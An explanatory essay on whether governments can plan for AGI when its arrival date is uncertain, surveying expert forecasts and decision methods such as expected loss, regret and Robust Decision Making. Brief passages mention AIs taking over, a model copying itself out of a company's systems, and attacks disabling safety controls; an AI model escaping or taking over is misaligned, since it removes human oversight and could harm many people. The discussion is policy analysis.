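# Whether governments can plan for AGI when its arrival date is uncertain

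## What is uncertain about the arrival of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build both, and informed people disagree about when they will succeed. Some expect AGI within two or three years, while others think it may not come this century. The date matters to governments because a law, a budget line or a new agency can take years to put into operation after it is decided on, a delay known as lead time. A measure will be too late if AGI arrives within its lead time, and may be outdated if AGI arrives decades afterwards.

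### Definitions and the dates they produce

Part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is over what the term means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Some forecasters require AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Others define "transformative AI" by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that causes change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score partial progress towards AGI across ten areas of human cognition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%.

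Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, defines as AI that does every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a gap of 69 years. The dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Perhaps respondents pictured a laboratory result in the first case and the replacement of human workers in the second, or perhaps many had no settled view and were swayed by the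 wording. Even within a single definition, Sarma and colleagues note, changing how the question is framed can move the date by ten to fifteen years.

Those figures are out of date. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and the headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with the words "sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates, collected in April and May 2026 from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of scientists, industry figures, economists and skilled forecasters. The forecasts concern an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most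 of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, also said 80%, with a median of 2047.

It is easy to overlook that the experts' dates assume AGI will arrive at some point. Multiplied by the experts' probability that it arrives at all, their estimates imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance passing 50% in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying one median by another. A briefing note that said "experts expect AGI in 2050" would put the median several years too early.

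The term "AGI" is still useful. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for AI, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers at the bottom can plan for the cloud even though they won't be able to name the minute they entered it. In this comparison, the hikers have already reached the first mist, since some commentators argue that current systems qualify as AGI.

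### Timelines as distributions

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. People usually quote only its median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Forethought sets out a forecast he held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. By his forecast, an administration that planned only for the most likely term would have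 about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Suppose a measure takes five years to build, and the wait for AGI follows a lognormal distribution, which has an early hump and a long right-hand tail, much like the curves forecasters draw. The chance that AGI arrives before the measure is ready is then Φ((ln 5 − ln *m*)/*s*), where *m* is the median wait in years, *s* sets the spread and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

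| Median wait | Narrow spread (*s* = 0.5) | Middling spread (*s* = 1) | Broad spread (*s* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.3% | 8% | 18% |
| 15 years | 1% | 14% | 23% |
| 10 years | 8% | 24% | 32% |

Moving the median from 15 years to 10 raises the chance that AGI arrives before the measure is ready from 14% to 24% in the middle column, and multiplies it about sixfold in the narrow column. The spread matters as much. An adviser with a 15-year median and a broad spread gives almost the same probability of AGI within five years as one with a 10-year median and a middling spread, and that probability decides whether to start building. Real forecasts tend towards the broad spreads on the right of the table. The Forethought essay, for example, gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval running from 3 years to 100.

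### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

AI in December 2026 is well ahead of what most forecasters expected two years ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. AI's abilities have also been uneven. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described models that were competent in coding, mathematics and medicine but failed on tasks unlike those in their training and reasoned inconsistently over several steps.

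The heads of the leading laboratories give early dates for AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years (Tasneem Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and proposes an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, sets a lower bar, "minimal AGI", and has long given it about even odds of arriving by 2028. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company target for one occupation rather than a forecast of AGI.

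Forecasts from outside the laboratories have moved both later and earlier. In late 2025 several prominent forecasters pushed their dates back. Kokotajlo went from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI "a decade away". Sarma and colleagues took this as a healthy sign that forecasters were responding to evidence, and pointed out that both dates were still far earlier than the medians of five years before. The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post of 10 November by a group that includes Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows things down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given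 only even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues base their revision largely on one estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range for an estimate used to move a date by a year or more. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the conclusion. Others have also revised their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.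 He adds that many sceptics remain.

Swings in the forecasts may matter more to a legislature than any single date. Kokotajlo pushed his central estimate back by about three years and then reversed much of that change, all in roughly a year and a half, which is well within the life of an ordinary bill.

### The slow-diffusion view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept much of the technical progress but expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Sarma and colleagues make the argument easier to test by separating three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then people use it in products and workflows; then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. When American factories electrified, the productivity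 gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after adoption because owners had to reorganise their work around the new power source. Advocates of slow diffusion expect regulation, liability, retraining and public resistance to slow AI's spread in similar ways. On this view, an engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

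The main reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI could be adopted faster. Software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might learn a firm's procedures on the job and remove obstacles to its own adoption, which electricity could not do.

The evidence so far could indicate either the start of a long delay before AI has large economic effects or the early part of a steep rise. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment yet, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. But OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

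Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments will have time to adapt, some ministries will have less of it than others. A labour ministry can watch the third stage and adjust as effects appear, but a security ministry has to watch the first. A model that finds software vulnerabilities or assists with biological weapons is dangerous before the wider economy has adopted it, and possibly before the public knows it exists.

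### Why the forecasts are hard to check

AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and earlier predictions about AI are discouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts, or either from past predictions that had failed. They also found, on limited data, a tendency to predict that AGI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made.

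Shorter-range forecasts can be checked, and they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd notes that the median respondent in the 2024 survey of AI researchers expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 30%. AI appears to have done this ten months after the paper was published. In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

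Planners may have reason to be cautious about concluding that AGI will also come sooner than the panels think. Mathematics and coding have answers that a machine can check, but much of what an office worker does has none.

 The same forecasters who missed the mathematics were right about GDP and employment.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, quickly become too easy to measure further progress. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023, and leading models now have such similar high scores that the test hardly distinguishes them. FrontierMath, at 94%, also has little room left to show improvement. High scores can also mislead. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data. Sarma and colleagues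 say that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, which contributing mathematicians learned only on the day OpenAI announced a result on it.

Expectations about AI progress also vary with who is forecasting. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff see unreleased models and have other information that outsiders lack, but they also work for a firm that gains when investors and customers share their belief. Even so, discounting what the companies say would have made a forecaster less accurate over the past 18 months. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were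 only a little too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had himself argued for early AGI, and his scoring covers one short period, so it is weak evidence about the next decade, but it is still a reason not to assume that forecasters with a stake in the answer are wrong.

### Calculable risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer cannot predict a particular fire, but it can use records of many thousands of fires to estimate their frequency and calculate a premium. A decision involves deep uncertainty when the parties to it do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes.

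Informed people disagree about when AGI will arrive, what would produce it, and which policies should follow. Their forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, so averaging the answers hides a real dispute. Researchers also disagree about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough and how far AI can speed up its own development. Even if a security official and an investor accept the same forecast, they can want opposite policies because they have different values. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that experts disagreed on almost everything about frontier AI in 2035, but agreed that governments are failing to keep pace.

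The arrival date of AGI is deeply uncertain, but some evidence about it is still useful. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecast dates as robust signals, and specific arrival years as weak ones. A government can use the robust signals to decide how often to reassess the timing, even if it cannot use specific years to set a deadline.

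It has become hard to describe AGI as "low probability, high impact", the label officials often give remote catastrophes. Even the cautious figures from the spring 2026 panel imply about a one in five chance of a demanding form of AGI by 2039, and the Forethought essay gives transformative AI about the same odds within five years. The "high impact" part of the label still fits, since experts on the panel gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank in importance with agriculture or the rise of humans. Serious harm could also come before AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

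"Low probability" may still be right for narrower claims, such as superintelligence arriving within the next few months. For AGI arriving while a law passed today is still in force, the closer comparison is Forethought's example of a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also find it credible that there will be no eruption.

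## How to choose a policy without a reliable forecast

A government that does not know when AGI will arrive still has to choose a policy, even if that policy is to wait. Decision theorists and policy analysts have developed several methods for making such choices. Some of these methods require a probability for every possible future while others require none, and different methods can lead to different policies for the same problem.

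### A worked example

Suppose a government can wait, build capacity, or impose strict rules on AI developers now. Building capacity means hiring technical staff, learning to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and preparing emergency plans. Suppose also that AGI will arrive within 3 years, in about 10 years, or after 25 years. The table shows the loss from each option in each case, counting both the harm from AGI and the cost of the policy itself. The figures are invented.

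| Policy | AGI within 3 years | AGI in about 10 years | AGI after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Building capacity now | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Strict rules now | 30 | 25 | 25 |

The usual way is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the policy's loss in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. Suppose three advisers accept every figure in the table but disagree about the timeline.

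| Chances of the three arrival dates | Waiting | Building capacity | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 8%, 90% | **5.2** | 6.5 | 25.1 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 22 | **11.5** | 25.5 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 84 | 34 | **29** |

An adviser who is nearly sure that AGI is far off recommends waiting, one who is nearly sure that it is close recommends strict rules, and one who is less sure either way recommends building capacity.

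Advisers who disagree about the forecast can often still agree on a policy, because building capacity is the best choice over a wide range of forecasts. If the chance of AGI in about 10 years is 30%, capacity has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of AGI within 3 years is below about 57%. Two advisers who put that chance at 5% and 50% could therefore both choose capacity. Small differences do matter near a threshold, though. The adviser who recommended waiting gave AGI within 3 years a 2% chance, and should switch to capacity if that figure rises above 4% and the chance of a late arrival falls by the same amount.

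A government that trusts none of these probabilities can compare the worst outcome of each policy. The largest possible loss is 100 from waiting, 40 from capacity and 30 from strict rules, so the government would choose strict rules. But this criterion ignores everything except the worst case. The government would still choose strict rules if they led to a loss of 30 in every future, or if the chance of AGI within 3 years were one in a million.

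Another criterion is to pick the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. Regret is the gap between a policy's outcome and that of the best available policy in the same future. If AGI arrives within 3 years, strict rules are the best policy, at 30, so a government that waited has a regret of 70.

| Policy | Regret if within 3 years | Regret if about 10 years | Regret if after 25 years | Largest regret |
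|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 70 | 25 | 0 | 70 |
| Building capacity now | 10 | 0 | 5 | **10** |
| Strict rules now | 0 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

Capacity wins by a wide margin here, but only because it works quickly. If the new agency instead needs four years to recruit staff and get access to models, it does little good when AGI arrives within 3 years, and capacity's loss in that future rises from 40 to 90. Its largest regret rises to 60, so minimizing the largest regret now means choosing strict rules. With the chance of AGI in about 10 years still at 30%, strict rules also have a lower expected loss than capacity once the chance of AGI within 3 years passes about 21%, down from 57%. How fast a measure takes effect can therefore matter as much as the forecast, and a government usually knows more about its own recruitment than about AGI. Sarma and colleagues, whose review recommends building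 capacity, accept that much of it may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and put the quickest measures first.

### The value of waiting for information

The example makes waiting look worse than it is, because it assumes that a government that waits will do nothing whatever it learns, while a sensible one would watch events and act on them. Suppose that the government waits 3 years, that by then it knows whether AGI is about 10 or more than 25 years off, and that it can still build capacity in time for the 10-year date. Its losses become 100, 15 and 0. For the adviser in the middle, the expected loss from waiting falls from 22 to 14.5, which is still worse than the 11.5 from building capacity now. For the adviser who expects AGI late, it falls from 5.2 to 3.2, and waiting remains the best choice.

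Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. In this example, waiting to learn is better than building capacity now only if AGI within 3 years is less than one-twelfth as likely as AGI after 25 years. Even this threshold overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that 3 years of watching would settle the question, and forecasters have moved their dates back and then forward again in half that time.

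The same arithmetic limits how much a government should spend on better forecasts. If the adviser in the middle could learn the arrival date today, the government could pick the best policy for it, and the expected loss would fall by 4, from 11.5 to 7.5. Moving from waiting to building capacity reduces the expected loss by 10.5 without any new information. Even an accurate forecast can be of little help. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little from that about whether a given policy would change the chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different investment or diplomatic strategy.

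Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues for holding back in *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025). He takes transformative AI seriously and guessed that it would first appear between 2029 and 2035. But he wants much more confidence in a prediction to recommend a policy with real drawbacks than to act on it in his own life, because a mistaken law affects millions of people and is hard to undo. Early regulatory choices also constrain later ones. Ball's example is a California bill that would have written a computing power threshold into statute. The threshold was out of date before the governor had decided whether to sign. Ball thinks this danger is worse for AI than for other subjects because legislators don't yet know what they would be regulating.

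A reader replied in the comments that doing nothing during a critical window also commits a government to a path. Ball himself expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist. By the time legislators know which policy is right, they may no longer be able to pass it.

Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on which choice is easier to reverse. A government can disband a testing team more easily than it can repeal a licensing regime. The team's work also makes later information more useful, because somebody in government can then judge whether a new capability is dangerous. Ball, who objects mostly to strict rules and much less to building capacity, also favours "no regrets" measures that are worth taking whatever happens with transformative AI.

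### Robust Decision Making

Every calculation so far began with a table that already listed the policies, the futures and the outcomes. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theorists usually start with one too. For AGI, filling in the table is most of the work. Theorists also advise keeping the futures independent of the policies, which is difficult here because strict rules might delay AGI. Forecasts can affect the arrival date too. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic ones attract money and talent to the field, which may speed it up.

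Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium to help with this earlier stage. Analysts conventionally predict the future and then recommend the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this leads to gridlock when people dispute the prediction, and to overconfidence when they accept it. They start from a proposed policy instead and look for the futures in which it would fail. The work has four steps:

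1. Decision-makers list their goals, the policies they are considering and the main uncertainties, and agree on what would count as failure.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. They revise the policies to deal with those conditions, often by adding triggers for a later change of course, and compare what each revision costs with what it protects against. Then they repeat the cycle until the decision-makers settle on a policy.

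A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007. Its long-range plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling 600% more water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, counting it as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors caused the failures, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

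The managers then asked what they had to do at once and what they could put off. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30 when the plan kept the same early investments but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. The agency chose this adaptive version and added some early spending on recycling and water storage, which cut the failures to 25. A longer list of early measures would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. Even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the plan, because they could see its merits without accepting a climate forecast.

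The method can also expose an unexamined assumption. In 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. On almost any other assumption, the insurance saved taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe this as asking what one would have to believe to prefer one option to another. The 57% threshold in the worked example is an answer to the same kind of question.

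A government could use the method for AGI without agreeing on an arrival date. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply in which the analysts started with a target, meeting demand in 95% of years, and worked backwards to find the climates in which the existing reservoirs would miss it. That left two futures, "too dry" and "wet enough", and scientists had to estimate only the chance of each. A ministry planning a testing agency could likewise divide the future into AGI arriving before the agency is ready and AGI arriving afterwards. However, each category then covers very different outcomes, just as "too dry" includes both mild and severe shortages.

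The water agency had two advantages that an AI ministry lacks. Engineers understand how rainfall affects a reservoir, whereas any model of how an AI law affects safety would rest largely on guesswork, even if officials ran it a thousand times. Rainfall patterns also change slowly enough that a check every five years is sufficient, but Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments of AI will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The first and third steps are still useful without a good model, because officials can ask what would make a plan fail and how they would notice.

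### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound standard?

People who use Robust Decision Making tend to prefer a policy that does well enough in many futures over one that is best in the most likely future. This standard is called robust satisficing. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether it is a sound principle of rational choice.

The argument for it is that a policy can be optimal on someone's best-guess probabilities and catastrophic on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the probability distributions that the evidence allows. Someone who maximises expected value on a best guess listens to only one member, and so does someone who considers only the worst case, who listens to the most pessimistic.

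One objection is that the standard implicitly relies on probabilities. To say that a policy does well in most futures, an analyst has to count futures, and counting them equally looks a lot like treating them as equally likely. Readers can easily mistake the water plan's 120 failures in 200 futures for a 60% chance of failure. An analyst could make strict AGI rules look robust by filling the study with futures in which AGI arrives early.

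Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. If the evidence really supports no single distribution, then no committee member is correct, and the share of members who favour a policy is not a probability. They concede that this answer fails when analysts count futures instead of distributions, which is more common, because exactly one of the futures will happen. The objection is strong for AGI, but an official can avoid much of it by asking which conditions make a plan fail and paying less attention to how many of the listed futures contain them.

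Mogensen and Thorstad use a comparison to voting to argue for robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that is good enough under the largest number of distributions rather than the one that is best under the largest number. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% want the tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax alone would then win with 40%. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting and is also immune to vote-splitting, which matters because officials can always divide one policy into several versions.

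In the worked example, this approach breaks a tie among the three advisers, but the winner depends on where the limit on expected loss is set. If each adviser votes only for the policy they consider best, the result is a three-way tie. If each approves any policy with an expected loss below 20, capacity wins with two votes, while waiting gets one and strict rules get none. If the limit is 30, strict rules win with three votes, while capacity and waiting get two each. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how to set the limit.

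They do argue for setting the limit as a fixed level of performance rather than a level of regret, which RAND's analysts generally use. Regret depends on which other policies are on the list. If we add an emergency halt to AI development to the original loss table, with losses of 5, 60 and 90, nobody using the regret criterion would choose it, since its largest regret is 90. But adding it lowers the best achievable loss from 30 to 5 if AGI arrives within 3 years, which raises capacity's largest regret from 10 to 35. The largest regret for strict rules stays at 25, so they become the choice, although the losses for capacity and strict rules haven't changed.

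Regret is also a poor measure of catastrophe. If every available policy would have ended in disaster, each has a regret near zero. Lempert and his co-authors defended regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight, which fairly describes how officials think. But Mogensen and Thorstad's fixed threshold is more sensible for risks on the scale of human extinction.

Their support for robust satisficing is tentative. Other voting methods might do better than approval voting, and nobody has evidence that robust satisficing produces good results over the long run, because it is too early to see the results of long-range plans made with it.

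### Does under-preparing cost more than over-preparing?

Many people who want governments to act early argue more simply that preparing too little for AGI would be far worse than preparing too much. In Sarma and colleagues' account, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has only paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

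They also give two replies. The first is that preparation has opportunity costs, because money and attention spent on speculative futures are not available for present problems. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, and hinder people who use AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. Delay might also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, responding to the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people die now of causes that advanced AI might help to cure.

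This reply is much stronger against strict rules than against building capacity. The case for asymmetry compares the worst result of doing too little with the cheapest way of doing too much, so showing that testing teams are cheap insurance does not show that a licensing regime is too. In the worked example, if AGI arrives after 25 years, building capacity early has cost 5 and strict rules have cost 25.

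The other reply is that the argument can justify almost any spending. Suppose the loss from waiting when AGI arrives within 3 years is a million instead of 100. A one-in-10,000 chance of that future then adds 100 to the expected loss from waiting, which is more than the loss from strict rules in any future. An official could use the same reasoning to defend each further safety measure.

Governments can address this problem by asking how much a particular measure would reduce the loss. If a catastrophe would cause a million points of loss and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, a measure that reduces the loss by only ten points is worth very little, despite the size of the catastrophe. Advocates of early action should therefore have to explain how a measure would work, as well as how bad the outcome could be. Sarma and colleagues do not take a side in general and recommend looking for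 actions that are valuable in many futures. On security, however, they accept that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be substantially worse than building a testing system too early.

### Which policies depend on a timeline

Sarma and colleagues recommend separating policies that help on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a quite different technology, governments will benefit from technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. Aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on a short timeline, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce depends on a longer one. Officials who adopt either should state which timeline they are assuming, so that their successors know when to reconsider.

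They then match the timing of each kind of policy to the evidence that matters for it:

- **Security** should follow demonstrated capabilities and not wait for wide use, so governments need trusted access to models before release and staff who can assess them.
- **Research, infrastructure and training** should continue steadily, because they take years to pay off and stopping and starting is expensive.
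- **Economic adjustment** can follow observed effects such as job losses and changes in wages, although the systems for responding have to be in place beforehand.

This is good advice for a government that has done little, since it can start on much of the list without settling when AGI will arrive. The advice is less helpful for harder choices. A demonstrated capability does not always mean a greater danger, because attackers face practical obstacles and defenders can use the same tools. And if security policy waits for a demonstration, the government has only the time between the demonstration and the harm to respond. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, so their advice still depends partly on forecasts.

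### Triggers and their limits

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that prompts a review or a change of policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking a long timeline: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Ball has used a trigger in public. He opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, partly because models could not yet reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack well enough to make near-term catastrophe likely. He promised to change his position if they gained that ability. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, he experimented with it for a few weeks, decided it met his condition, and later supported a successor bill, SB 53. The promise made it harder for him to change the condition later, but he still had to judge whether it had been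 met.

Getting a government to do this is much harder. Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers can work as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People struggle to specify the right threshold in advance, argue about its significance when a model crosses it, and need a response that fits circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore want indicators to structure regular assessment without committing anyone to a particular response. But a review with no commitment attached may lead only to another report. A reasonable compromise would be to make the review automatic and require a named official to make a decision by a deadline, without fixing in advance what that decision should be.

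AI companies already use triggers in their safety policies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal thresholds at which they must add safeguards or withhold a model. But each threshold covers only one company and one type of hazard. They do not cover, for example, a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of a company's systems and then does nothing obviously dangerous.

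Triggers also fail through false alarms, which damage their credibility and create pressure to relax them, and through missed alarms, which let harm build up. Triggers depend on people continuing to collect and interpret the data, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding a live monitoring system decays into occasional check-ins. Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate, because they no longer expected the others to contribute.

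Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a set of scenarios. They would specify what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps and conflicts before an emergency. Companies have reasons to resist, since a detailed plan limits their freedom and may reveal their priorities to competitors. But the proposal addresses a weakness of triggers, which are of little use if nobody knows how the others will respond to them.

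### Do the right actions depend on timelines at all?

If good policies are the same on most timelines, arguing about dates may be a waste of effort. Miles Brundage took roughly this view in 2022, when he worked on policy at OpenAI. He granted that a government should act differently if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred. Within a more reasonable range, he thought the priorities were much the same: better risk assessment, competent people in government and companies, serious regulation, and basic safety research. Even correct forecasts of better language models had not helped him and his colleagues prepare very much.

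Critics replied that a difference of more than a few years changes the plan. If AGI is close, only a handful of companies can build it, so persuading those companies may achieve more than a law that takes years to pass. If it is further off, more companies and governments will be involved, and there is time to train students and negotiate national policy. The probability of early AGI also affects how much to spend on measures useful only if AGI comes soon.

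*Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how attention to dates can make decisions worse. It reports that some people have abandoned projects that would do the most good around 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. They treat the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline, but AGI may well arrive later, and a project also does good before its impact peaks.

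Brundage's advice later became tied to a short timeline. In late 2024 he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain within a few years. He urged people to act within months and called for comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, which did not happen. In early 2026 he argued in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that governments could now hope at best to prevent most of the worst outcomes with a fraction of the effort he would have liked. He thought that qualified auditors might have been able to examine hundreds of AI companies with an earlier start, but would now have to concentrate on a few dozen at most and on a narrow set of risks.

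Brundage still wanted regulation, auditing and safety research, but the shorter timeline changed how much of each he thought possible and what had to come first. That fits the worked example, in which building capacity is the best policy across a wide range of forecasts but the advice changes near the extremes. A legislature can probably agree to set up a testing agency without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. That question will be harder to avoid when it decides how large the agency should be, how soon it must open, and whether to impose strict rules in the meantime.

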